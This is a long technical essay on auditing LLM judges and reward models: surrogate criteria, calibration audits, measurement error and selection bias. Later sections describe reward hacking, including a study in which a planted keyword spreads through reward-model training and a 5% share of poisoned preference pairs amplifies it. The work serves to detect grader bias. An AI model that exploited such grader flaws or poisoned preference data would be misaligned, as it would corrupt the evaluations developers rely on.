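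T-MEX doesn't assume that scores rise linearly with quality, and it can detect a preference that all the graders share, provided the data includes the preferred attribute. But it requires data on the true causes of the scores, whereas VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's tests work when quality is hidden. For a grader, T-MEX would need reliable labels for accuracy and clarity, which are expensive. With noisy labels, a fair grader may again appear to respond to length.

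### What if quality is a sum of parts?

The one-factor model assumes that quality is a single thing that causes all the scores. But quality may be a name for several separate virtues. A good medical answer, for example, is accurate, is easy to follow and tells the patient when to seek urgent care. A new policy might improve only the advice about urgent care, raising the score on that rubric item by 0.6 and leaving the others unchanged. The test will then reject the structural model even though every item was graded correctly, so the rejection is evidence against the assumption of a single cause and not against the grader.

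VanderWeele and Vansteelandt interpret their own result similarly. The total score on the Satisfaction with Life Scale may still be a useful summary, so they don't conclude that the scale is bad. They say that whether an absence of regret belongs in life satisfaction is a conceptual question that can't be answered from the data.

The rejection still matters for how a developer uses the total. An accurate but confusing policy can have the same total as a clear but wrong one, and the ranking of policies will depend on the weights in the sum. Training can also weaken the correlations between qualities. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that if a treatment affects only some of the indicators, the factor structure can change as the treatment becomes more common. Reinforcement learning on a rubric could have this effect by improving scores on the criteria that are easiest to satisfy. A one-factor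 model that fitted the original policy's responses might then fit the trained policy's poorly.

One response to this objection is to allow several factors. The theorem still applies, but each grader's shift must then be a weighted sum of the changes in the factors. Suppose three graders weight accuracy by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and clarity by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If a new policy raises the first two scores by 0.40 and 0.30, the third must rise by 0.10, because only a gain of 0.5 in accuracy with no change in clarity fits the first two. A rise of 0.40 in the third score would contradict the two-factor model. But the calculation would be identical if the second factor were length instead of clarity, so the data can support a second factor without showing whether it is part of quality.

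Another response is to examine groups of related items. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) treats a drug's extra effect on a particular symptom as uniform differential item functioning (DIF) caused by the drug, and describes how to test whether the subscale a symptom belongs to explains such differences. A developer could similarly test whether a new policy's gains are concentrated in one group of rubric items, such as those about safety.

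How much a rejection counts against a grader therefore depends on what the graders were supposed to measure. Scores for accuracy, clarity and safety need not change in proportion, so a rejection there is weak evidence of a fault. It is stronger evidence if three judges are all meant to rate only accuracy, although they may weight parts of accuracy, such as correct facts and correct reasoning, differently. A developer who suspects that one judge rewards something besides accuracy would learn more by comparing it with other judges of accuracy than with the rest of the rubric.

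## Checking a grader against trusted labels for each new policy

Graders that share a taste can pass every check that compares them with one another, including whether their scores shift in proportion to their loadings. To detect a shared taste, a developer needs *trusted labels*, which are expensive judgements treated as the target, such as experts' ratings. Few developers can afford a trusted label for every response, so they label a small sample and use it to interpret the grader's scores for the rest. That interpretation can become wrong when the policy changes.

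### The score as a surrogate

Medical researchers have a similar problem when an outcome takes years to observe. They measure a *surrogate* instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. For a grader, the score S is the surrogate, the trusted label Y is the outcome, and the policy M is the treatment.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out in plain form. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate. The last requirement, usually called the Prentice criterion, is

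$$Y \perp M \mid S.$$

Once we know a response's score, knowing which policy wrote it should not help us predict its trusted label. The score is a surrogate for that label, and a surrogate can meet this criterion for one treatment (here, a policy) but fail it for another. A grader that works for one policy therefore needs to be checked again for the next.

When the criterion fails, the surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse, even though the two are positively related. This is called the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved it, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

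The same can happen with a grader that rewards padding. Suppose the trusted label equals quality, and the score is quality plus 0.01 points per word.

| Policy | Trusted labels of three responses | Words in each | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | 5, 6, 7 | 200 | 7, 8, 9 |
| new | 4, 5, 6 | 500 | 9, 10, 11 |

The average score rises from 8 to 10 while the average label falls from 6 to 5. Within each policy, the scores rank the responses in the same order as the labels, so a developer who validated the grader on either policy alone would find nothing wrong. The Prentice criterion fails because a score of 9 corresponds to a label of 7 under the old policy and 4 under the new one.

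*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- responses with higher scores tend to have better outcomes;
- the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to exceed any given score;
- among responses with the same score, the new policy's outcomes are at least as good as the old policy's.

The padding example violates only the third condition. A developer can check the second condition from scores alone, but checking the third requires trusted labels for the new policy's responses.

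### A fair grader can violate the criterion too

In the running graph, quality affects both the score and the label, so the path M → Q → Y stays open when we hold the score fixed. The Prentice criterion therefore generally fails even without the disputed arrow from length to score, unless we can infer quality exactly from the score. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes more generally that the Prentice criteria don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

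Suppose quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the old policy, the score is quality plus an independent error with variance 1, and both are normally distributed. Half of the variation in scores is error, so old responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1. If a new policy raises average quality to 1 and the variance stays the same, its responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1.5, because less of their score is due to error on average. The same score therefore implies different quality under the two policies, even though the grader scores both in the same way.

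### Calibrating scores to trusted labels

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a method, CJE, that replaces the Prentice criterion with a weaker condition. In its causal graph, the policy affects the response, and the response affects both the judge's score and the trusted label, which do not affect each other. Dashed arrows from the policy and from the environment, such as the time period, mark where the relation between score and label might change.

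The method first converts scores into predicted labels. The developer collects trusted labels for a random sample of the old policy's responses and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The fitting procedure, *isotonic regression*, averages neighbouring labels wherever a higher score has a lower label. For example, if responses with scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 have labels of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the middle two become 0.4 each, and the average of all four labels stays at 0.45.

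The curve can also account for response length. A first regression predicts the label from score and length, and isotonic regression then adjusts the predictions. The developer doesn't need to know whether length affects the score, because the regression estimates the average trusted label for long responses with a score of 80, whatever the reason for that average. If the people who provide the labels favor longer responses, the calibrated scores will have the same bias.

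### Auditing the mean residual

A curve fitted to the old policy may be wrong for the new one. If $f$ is the curve, the *residual* of a response is its trusted label minus its predicted label, and for any policy $\pi'$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f(S,X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,Y - f(S,X)\,],$$

where $X$ stands for anything besides the score that the curve uses, such as length. The left side is the error in the policy's estimated average, so the estimate is right if and only if the residuals average zero. The audit tests this in four steps:

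1. Score the new policy's responses and convert the scores into predicted labels with the old curve.
2. Collect trusted labels for a random sample of these responses. Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200.
3. Average the residuals and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero.
4. If it does, fit a new curve for this policy or decline to report its average.

The Prentice criterion requires the labels to have the same distribution under both policies at every score, while the audit requires only that the residuals average zero. If the criterion holds and the curve is accurate, the residuals will average zero, but they can also average zero when the criterion fails.

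In the padding example, the old curve maps scores of 7, 8 and 9 to labels of 5, 6 and 7. It has no data above 9, so it stays flat there and predicts 7 for all three new responses. Their true average is 5, so the mean residual is −2 and the curve would fail an audit with enough labels. By default, Landesberg and Narayan's method also raises a flag when more than 5% of a policy's scores fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at the edge.

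### The benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with five policies answering each one. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, and the second differed only in its random seed. The third was Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth was the 70B model with an unusual system prompt, and the fifth was the 70B model with an instruction to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 provided the trusted labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

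The audit used the base policy's curve. The second, third and fourth policies passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed with a mean residual of −0.31, meaning its calibrated scores were on average 0.31 higher than its labels.

The table shows how well the scores estimated the policies' average labels, across sample sizes of 500 to about 5,000, with 5% to 100% of each sample labelled. The unhelpful policy is included in the rankings but not in the errors.

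| Method | Typical error (RMSE) | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| raw scores | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| monotone curve | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| curve with length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

Calibration greatly reduced the error but had less effect on the ranking, as expected, since a rising curve mostly preserves the order of the scores. Most of the improvement in ranking came from adding length. With all the prompts and 5% of responses labelled, accuracy reached 99%. These figures partly reflect the choice of policies, because four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful policy.

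The confidence intervals show the benefit of calibration more clearly. A 95% interval should contain the true average 95% of the time, but intervals around the raw average scores contained it 0% of the time. These intervals account for the random choice of prompts but not for the judge's bias, so collecting more scores only narrows them around the wrong value. Calibration alone wasn't enough, because intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact still contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve on resampled data and adding the average residual of the labelled responses raised this to about 95%.

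All these results measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people. The documentation for CJE, the researchers' free software for the method, states that the benchmark is "not human validation". GPT-5 and the judge are both OpenAI models and received the same grading prompt, so they may share preferences that people don't have, and calibration would preserve these. Because the researchers also offer the software, an independent replication would be worth having.

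The documentation also reports a test against physicians' grades of 29,511 records from HealthBench. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, overestimated how often responses met the physicians' criteria by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After calibration with 5% of the labels, the estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the physicians' rate. This is better evidence about agreement with human judgment, but it comes from a single random selection of labels from existing data, and the test did not check whether a calibration curve transfers to a new policy.

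### What a failed audit does not show

A fair grader can fail the audit if its scores are noisy. In the example where quality and error both have variance 1, the curve that correctly fits the old policy predicts a label equal to half the score. The better policy has an average score of 1 and an average label of 1, but the curve predicts 0.5, so the mean residual is +0.5. A noisy grader's curve understates large improvements and overstates the quality of much worse policies. So the unhelpful policy's mean residual of −0.31 may partly reflect noise in GPT-4.1 nano's scores, rather than a tendency to overrate misleading answers.

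In their second experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4o-mini to judge solutions to programming problems, where the trusted label is whether the code passes its tests. They fitted the curve to GPT-4o's code. The audit failed for code written by GPT-4o-mini itself, with a mean residual of −0.065, which they attribute to the judge favouring its own outputs.

The pass rates suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the judge couldn't tell good code from bad. GPT-4o's code passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 80.9%. The residual equals this entire 6.5-point difference, so the calibrated scores implied the same pass rate for both policies. A judge that couldn't tell good code from bad would produce exactly this result without favouring either policy. The paper's comparison of judges supports this reading, since the judge's *Youden index*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect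 judgement, was only 0.05 on code. GPT-4o-mini may still favour its own code, but this audit isn't evidence of it.

The failure is useful whatever its cause, because it shows that the old curve gives the wrong average for that policy. But to find out whether the grader is biased, a developer needs a different comparison, such as scoring code of equal quality from both models.

### How small a bias the audit can detect

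Passing the audit is weak evidence when the sample is small. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{100} = 0.03$ and a 95% margin of about 0.06. A bias of 0.05 is within that margin, so a grader with that bias will often pass.

| Trusted labels | 95% margin | Chance that a bias of 0.05 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.083 | 78% |
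| 100 | 0.059 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.042 | 35% |
| 400 | 0.029 | 8% |

These figures ignore uncertainty in the fitted curve, and that uncertainty makes bias harder to detect. A bias of 0.05 is large enough to matter, since Landesberg and Narayan choose their sample sizes to detect differences of 0.02 between policies. The audit would need about 1,760 labels per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.02.

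In the benchmark, the researchers audited four policies and applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold for each from 5% to 1.25%. With 100 labels, this raises the chance of missing a bias of 0.05 from 62% to 80%. A false alarm only leads to some extra labelling, but a missed bias could lead the developer to release the wrong policy.

It would be safer to pass a policy only if the whole confidence interval for the mean residual lies within a tolerated range. With a tolerance of ±0.05, 100 labels could never be enough, because the margin of error is 0.059. An unbiased grader would need about 380 labels to have an 80% chance of passing. The current software reports some audits as inconclusive and marks a reused curve as not checked until someone audits it, which is better than treating every non-significant result as a pass.

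### Errors that cancel between groups

A larger sample doesn't reveal errors that cancel out. Suppose half of a policy's prompts are medical and half are casual, and the calibrated scores understate the quality of medical answers by 0.1 and overstate the quality of casual ones by 0.1. The mean residual is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times (-0.1) = 0$, so the policy will pass 95% of the time at any sample size. If the policy later serves users who ask medical questions 80% of the time, the same errors will make the scores understate its average quality by 0.06. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this limitation and suggest auditing subgroups, or ranges of the score, separately.

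Auditing each group separately takes more labels. Splitting 100 labels between the two groups leaves 50 for each and a margin of 0.083, so each audit would detect its error of 0.1 only about 65% of the time. Keeping the original margin of 0.06 takes 100 labels per group, or 1,000 for ten groups. Ten audits at the 5% level also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Applying a Bonferroni correction while keeping the same margin roughly doubles the total to 2,050 labels. The developer must also think of the right groups to audit.

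Audits reduce the method's savings. In the benchmark's main example, 250 trusted labels were enough to fit the curve, and the total cost was 14 times lower than labelling all five policies in full. Those figures exclude audits. Auditing the other four policies with 100 labels each would add 400 labels, more than fitting the curve took. The total of 650 is still far fewer than the 25,000 needed for full labelling.

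### Other ways to use a few trusted labels

Once a developer has trusted labels for some of the new policy's responses, they can correct the grader's estimate instead of testing it. *Prediction-powered inference* does this, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judges that approve or reject responses. The corrected estimate is the judge's approval rate on all responses, minus the amount by which its approval rate on the labelled sample exceeds the rate given by the trusted labels.

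Suppose a judge approves 70% of 10,000 responses. On a separate random sample of 200 responses from the same policy, the judge approves 71% and people approve 62%. The judge's approval rate is 9 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 61%. If the judge and the people disagree on 28 of the 200, the 95% margin is about 5.1 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.7 points, so adding the judge's scores narrows the margin as much as about 145 extra human labels would. The correction is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge won't narrow the margin. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to search engines, where people label single documents but the measure of quality applies to a whole page of results.

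Anyone who has run an audit can make the same correction, since adding the mean residual to the calibrated average removes the bias. Landesberg and Narayan mention this but prefer fitting a new curve. With 100 audit labels, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of at least 0.06. Skipping the correction after a pass gives a narrower interval, but that interval doesn't account for a possible bias about as large as this margin. For a few policies, then, labelling some responses from each and correcting the estimates seems better than auditing a borrowed curve. The software's documentation now gives similar advice and recommends at least 20 random labels for each policy.

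Another method corrects for the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops it for LLM judges. If the judge approves a share $p$ of responses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are again its accuracy rates on good and bad responses, the share of good responses is

$$\theta = \frac{p + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.9$, an approval rate of 58% implies that 60% of responses are good. The error rates can stay the same when the policy improves, which is consistent with the running graph. If the policy affects the score only through quality, the probability of approving a good response doesn't depend on the share of responses that are good. A calibration curve relies on the probability that an approved response is good, which does depend on that share.

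Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 preference pairs. When they changed the share of wins in the labelled data to 30% or 70%, while the true share stayed near 51%, their own method was off by 0.14 in either direction, and the error-rate method was off by at most 0.007. But when the shares matched, the error-rate method's margin was nine times as wide as their own method's (0.136 against 0.015), mainly because the error-rate method reduces each score to a yes or no and divides by $\alpha + \beta - 1$, which was only about 0.4.

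The error-rate method fails when the judge's error rates change on the new policy. Suppose only 50% of the new policy's responses are good, but its bad answers are so fluent that the judge approves half of them instead of a tenth. The approval rate is then $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$, and the formula gives an estimate of 75% good responses. Both the raw and the corrected figures rose, even though the true share of good responses fell from 60% to 50%.

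| Method | What must stay the same under a new policy | Trusted labels from that policy |
|---|---|---|
| borrowed curve | average label, given the predicted one, at least on balance | none, or 50–200 to audit it |
| error-rate correction | the judge's error rates | none |
| prediction-powered inference | nothing | needed every time |

### Predicting the effects of future changes

A developer who changes a product every week may want to know whether improvements in the score generally predict improvements for users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, calls this property *trial-level surrogacy* and proves that it neither implies the Prentice criterion nor follows from it. For example, the fair but noisy grader violates the Prentice criterion, yet a policy that raises quality by 1 raises the average raw score by exactly 1. The borrowed curve makes the comparison less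 accurate because it predicts a gain of only 0.5.

Testing for trial-level surrogacy requires a record of many past changes, each with its effect on the score and its effect on users. Schultzberg ran this test on 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of online experiments. Although the measurements were precise, the relation between the two effects was so weak that his decision rule sent every change to a live experiment.

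Even a strong relation in past data may not hold for a new kind of change. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which studies language models as stand-ins for human participants, notes that historical checks can reveal a violated assumption but can never confirm that it holds for a truly novel treatment. And once developers start releasing changes based on scores alone, they stop collecting data on how those changes affect users, so they may not notice when the relation no longer holds. Schultzberg proposes running live experiments on a random share of the changes that would otherwise have skipped them.

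## When the tests give the wrong answer

A test can reject a correct graph, or miss a real fault, even if the developer runs it properly. The rating that stands in for quality may be noisy, someone may have filtered the data, or training may have changed the policy since the test.

### Holding a noisy rating fixed

If the disputed arrow is absent, length doesn't help predict the score once quality is known. Nobody observes quality, so a developer may hold a human rating fixed instead. But ratings contain errors, so responses with the same rating still differ in quality.

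Take the earlier example of a policy whose better responses are longer and a grader that ignores length. Quality has variance 1, and

$$S = Q + e_S, \qquad H = Q + e_H, \qquad L = 0.5\,Q + e_L,$$

where $e_S$ and $e_H$ have variance 1 and $e_L$ has variance 0.75, so that length also has variance 1. Length then correlates at 0.354 with both the score and the rating, and the score and rating correlate at 0.5. The partial correlation between length and score, given the rating, is

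$$\frac{0.354 - 0.354 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.125)(1-0.25)}} \approx 0.22.$$

Holding the rating fixed removes only half of the variance in quality. Among responses with the same rating, the longer ones are still better on average, and a fair grader scores them higher. The rating isn't on the path L ← Q → S, so by d-separation, holding it fixed doesn't block that path. The graph therefore doesn't imply that L and S are independent given the rating, and rejecting that independence is no evidence against the graph.

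| Responses | Chance that the fair grader fails at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 200 | 87% |
| 400 | 99% |

More data makes the false alarms more frequent, because the leftover association is real and is easier to detect in a larger sample. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 days on which people rated the heat instead of measuring it. Controlling for the ratings left a significant association between ice cream and deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

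They also found that false alarms are usually most common when the rating is moderately reliable. A rating that is almost pure noise is a poor control, but in their simulations the variable of interest was equally noisy, so the tests could detect very little. Length is measured without noise, so in the example above, the partial correlation rises towards 0.35 as the rating gets less reliable, and false alarms become more likely.

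### Correcting for the rating's error

The *reliability* of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from the thing it measures, which here is 0.5. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, uses it to repair the test. If all the relations are linear and only quality connects length and score, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(L,S) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L,H)\,\mathrm{cov}(H,S)}{\mathrm{var}(H) - \mathrm{var}(e_H)}.$$

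In the example, the right side is 0.5 × 1 / (2 − 1) = 0.5, which is the actual covariance between length and score. Ignoring the error would mean dividing by 2 instead of 1, which gives 0.25 and leaves the other 0.25 of the covariance unexplained.

The correction depends on knowing the reliability. The table shows the covariance left unexplained when we assume different reliabilities, for the fair grader and for one that adds 0.2 points per unit of length. The true reliability is 0.5 in every case.

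| Assumed reliability | Fair grader | Grader that rewards length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

Someone who assumed a reliability of 0.4 would conclude that the fair grader penalises length and that the biased one is nearly fair. When there is only one rating per response, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. A developer who is confident that the reliability lies between 0.45 and 0.6 could still conclude that the second grader rewards length, because its unexplained covariance is positive throughout that range. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) describes a similar method that needs only an upper limit on the error and classifies a relation as unknown when the limit is too loose to settle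 it.

### Using two independent ratings

A second rating of each response removes the need to guess. If the two raters' errors are independent, quality is the only thing their ratings $H_1$ and $H_2$ share, and the correction becomes

$$\mathrm{cov}(L,S)\,\mathrm{cov}(H_1,H_2) = \mathrm{cov}(L,H_1)\,\mathrm{cov}(S,H_2).$$

This is a tetrad constraint in which length and score take the places of two graders. (Pearl derives it too, but the printed formula has two covariances in the wrong places.) For the fair grader, both sides equal 0.5. For the grader that adds 0.2 points per unit of length, the left side is 0.70 and the right side is 0.55. With 400 responses, the test would detect this difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires nearly 800 responses, each rated twice.

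Controlling for the average of the two ratings is less effective because the average still contains error. The partial correlation falls only from 0.22 to 0.16, and a fair grader would fail the test 89% of the time with 400 responses. Even an average of ten ratings leaves a partial correlation of 0.05.

The raters' errors have to be independent. If one person rates everything twice and repeats the same mistakes, the ratings agree too well and the correction is too small. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the left side of the constraint rises to 0.75 and the fair grader fails the test. The test also misses any bias that all graders share. For example, if the raters reward length just as the grader does, the constraint holds despite the bias.

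Coarse rating scales cause a related problem. Suppose people judge quality perfectly but can only give a thumbs up to the better half of responses and a thumbs down to the rest. If quality is normally distributed, 36% of its variance remains among responses with the same rating. A five-point scale, with each point used equally often, leaves about 10%. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for variables that researchers observe only on coarse scales like these. It assumes that the underlying variables would be jointly normal after suitable rescaling. Methods of this kind have reduced the data to two values, which wastes information. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers a version that avoids this loss.

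In *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) prove that two independent stand-ins for a hidden common cause can identify a causal effect without a linear model or a known error rate, if the stand-ins carry enough information about the hidden cause. With a single stand-in, we can still test whether there is any effect.

### Filtering creates dependence

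Suppose responses are divided equally among good and long, good and short, bad and long, and bad and short, so that quality and length are independent. A developer keeps every response that is good or long, which removes only the bad short ones. All the remaining short responses are good, but only half of the long ones are. Quality and length now have a correlation of −0.5, so a grader that scores quality exactly will appear to penalise length.

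Quality and length both affect whether a response stays in the dataset, so staying in is a collider, and anyone who uses the dataset automatically holds it fixed. Statisticians call the resulting distortion Berkson's bias, after a physician and statistician who drew attention to it in the 1940s. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) gives the example of a college that admits people for either athletic or academic ability. Among its students, the two abilities are strongly negatively related because the college turned away everyone who had neither.

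*Best-of-n sampling* has a similar effect. A developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one a grader scores highest. Suppose the grader gives one point for quality and one for length, and breaks ties at random.

| | Before selection | Best of two | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| short responses that are good | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| long responses that are good | 50% | 64% | 81% |

Because the first grader rewards length, a short response has to be better than a long one to win. If the developer then tests a second, fair grader on the winners, that grader will appear to penalise length. The first grader's bonus for length will also appear to be 0.84 points instead of 1. If the first grader had ignored length, selecting the winners would not have created an association between length and quality.

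Filtering preference pairs can be worse. Liu and colleagues trained on a public collection of 700,000 pairs, whose compilers had deleted pairs with similar scores (where scores were available) because such pairs are more likely to have wrong labels. Suppose that in each pair one response is better by a point and one is longer by a point, independently, and that the score is the sum of quality and length. The scores then differ by 2 if the better response is also longer, and tie if it is shorter. Deleting the ties leaves only pairs in which the longer response is better, so quality and length become perfectly correlated and the remaining data can't separate their effects. With real scores the correlation would not be perfect, but the filter still tends to remove pairs in which the better response is shorter, which a developer needs to separate the two effects.

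*The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) points out that selection can also mislead without a collider. If a grader rewards length only on technical prompts and the dataset contains mostly casual ones, the estimated average effect will be too small for a product that serves engineers. If the dataset records the type of prompt, the developer can easily fix this by estimating the effect for each type and reweighting to match the product's prompts.

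The best remedy for the collider is to set aside a random sample of responses before any filtering and run the tests on that. If the filtering has already happened, a developer who knows each response's chance of passing the filter can give more weight to the kinds that rarely passed. This fails when some kinds never passed, like the bad short responses in the coin-flip example, and the developer then has to create them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly call for targeted interventions in preference data, rather than reliance on whatever combinations of features happen to occur.

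Filters should also be the same for every policy. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) shows that a selection rule that differs between environments can cause false alarms in a test that compares them, while a fixed rule does not. A developer who removes refusals from one policy's responses but not another's risks a false alarm of this kind.

Some exclusions are less obvious than an explicit filter. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of models that choose among sampled answers about long videos, compares methods only on questions where both gave a valid answer. Failures to answer are unlikely to be random, so leaving those questions out is a form of selection. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with missing answers counted as wrong, and their conclusions did not change. The same check takes almost no extra work in an audit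 of a grader.

### Optimisation changes the data

Suppose a phrase appears in 3 of 3,000 responses and raises the score by 0.5 points, where scores have a standard deviation of 1. Comparing responses with and without the phrase detects this bonus 14% of the time at the 5% significance level. If the developer tests 40 attributes and applies a Bonferroni correction, the chance of detecting it falls below 1%. The bonus hardly matters at first because the phrase is so rare, but training rewards the policy for using it.

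The usual training objective, the average score minus $\beta$ times the distance from the starting model, has a known solution. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the phrase is otherwise unrelated to the score, its frequency rises from 0.1% to 96%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises only to 13%. Training usually stops before reaching these frequencies. Best-of-n sampling is safer in this respect because it can only choose from what the policy already writes. With 16 samples per prompt, at most 1.6% of the selected samples would contain the phrase.

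The power of the test changes as the phrase spreads.

| Share of 3,000 responses with the phrase | Chance of detecting the bonus |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 10% | over 99% |
| 99% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 14% |

A developer who tests only before and after training could miss the bonus for the phrase both times, because almost no responses contain the phrase before training and almost all do afterwards.

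The mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models show how long such a habit can last. In March, after launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that mentioned such creatures. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

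### An experiment with a planted keyword

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, measured this kind of spread in a controlled setting. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time and a poor answer that didn't the rest of the time. They then followed the standard procedure: they sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank the responses, and trained a reward model on pairs of the best and worst response to each prompt.

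When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the keyword was correlated with quality, so it appeared only in the chosen response in 41.21% of the pairs and only in the rejected one in 0.12%. The reward model learned to favour the keyword, scoring the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised it from 20% to 60%.

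The researchers then repeated the best-of-n experiment with four independent reward models, all of which preferred the version *without* the keyword in matched pairs. The keyword still became more common, because the policy put it in its better answers. In the running graph, an attribute with no arrow to the score can still spread if the policy uses it more often in better answers. The four reward models would correctly pass a rewriting test, but a pass doesn't guarantee that training won't change how common the attribute is.

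Existing defences helped only partly. With Liu and colleagues' reward model, reinforcement learning raised the share of responses containing the keyword to at most 67%, but the trained policy beat the original only 70% of the time. Averaging the weights of several reward models produced a policy that won over 90% of the time, but the keyword appeared in 100% of its responses. Retraining the reward model on the new policy's responses made little difference for the next two rounds. It substantially suppressed the keyword only in the fifth round, when answers also improved more slowly. By then, both responses in most new pairs contained the keyword, so it could no longer explain the preferences.

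This policy is artificial, and Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces the same pattern. But a weaker link between keyword and quality also led to amplification, from 11.0% to 33.2% with 16 samples. When the researchers mixed pairs favouring the keyword into ordinary preference data, a 5% share was enough to produce the effect.

### Which checks to repeat during training

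Several of the checks would have been informative if someone had run them on intermediate versions of the policy.

- **Counting words.** Comparing the words in new responses with those in the starting policy's responses takes no labels and no guess about which word matters. With 500 responses from each, a rise in "AI" from 19% to 35% would usually stand out even after correcting for 10,000 words.
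- **Rewriting responses.** Adding or removing the keyword would have shown that the trained reward model favoured it. This test works however rare or common the keyword is, but someone has to suspect the keyword first, and the four independent reward models would pass.
- **Repeating the mean-residual audit.** Landesberg and Narayan intend their audit to be rerun for each policy or time period, so a developer can treat every saved version of the policy as a new one. Ten versions with 100 trusted labels each would take 1,000 labels.

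The audit is the most expensive of these and might well have missed the keyword. GPT-4.1 judged that the answers improved as the keyword spread, so the trusted labels would have risen along with the scores. A developer needs both an audit of average quality, to detect scores that have become too generous, and a method of counting words, to detect changes in the policy. In the training run where responses to a rubric more than doubled in length, a plot of length would have shown when to repeat the other tests.

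### Telling a wrong graph from a wrong test

When a test rejects, the graph may be wrong or the test may be unreliable on this kind of data. No test of conditional independence works for every distribution, so a developer has to check the test on data like their own. One way is to simulate data in which the graph is true:

1. Fit the graph without the disputed arrow to the real data, including the error in the ratings.
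2. Keep the real prompts and lengths, and use the fitted graph to generate new ratings and scores.
3. Run the test on the simulated data exactly as on the real data, with the same sample size, rounding and filtering.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the rejections.

Every simulated grader is fair, so a sound test at the 5% level should reject about 50 times in 1,000, and chance alone rarely takes the count outside 36 to 64. In the noisy-rating example with 400 responses, the test would reject about 990 times, so the test is at fault.

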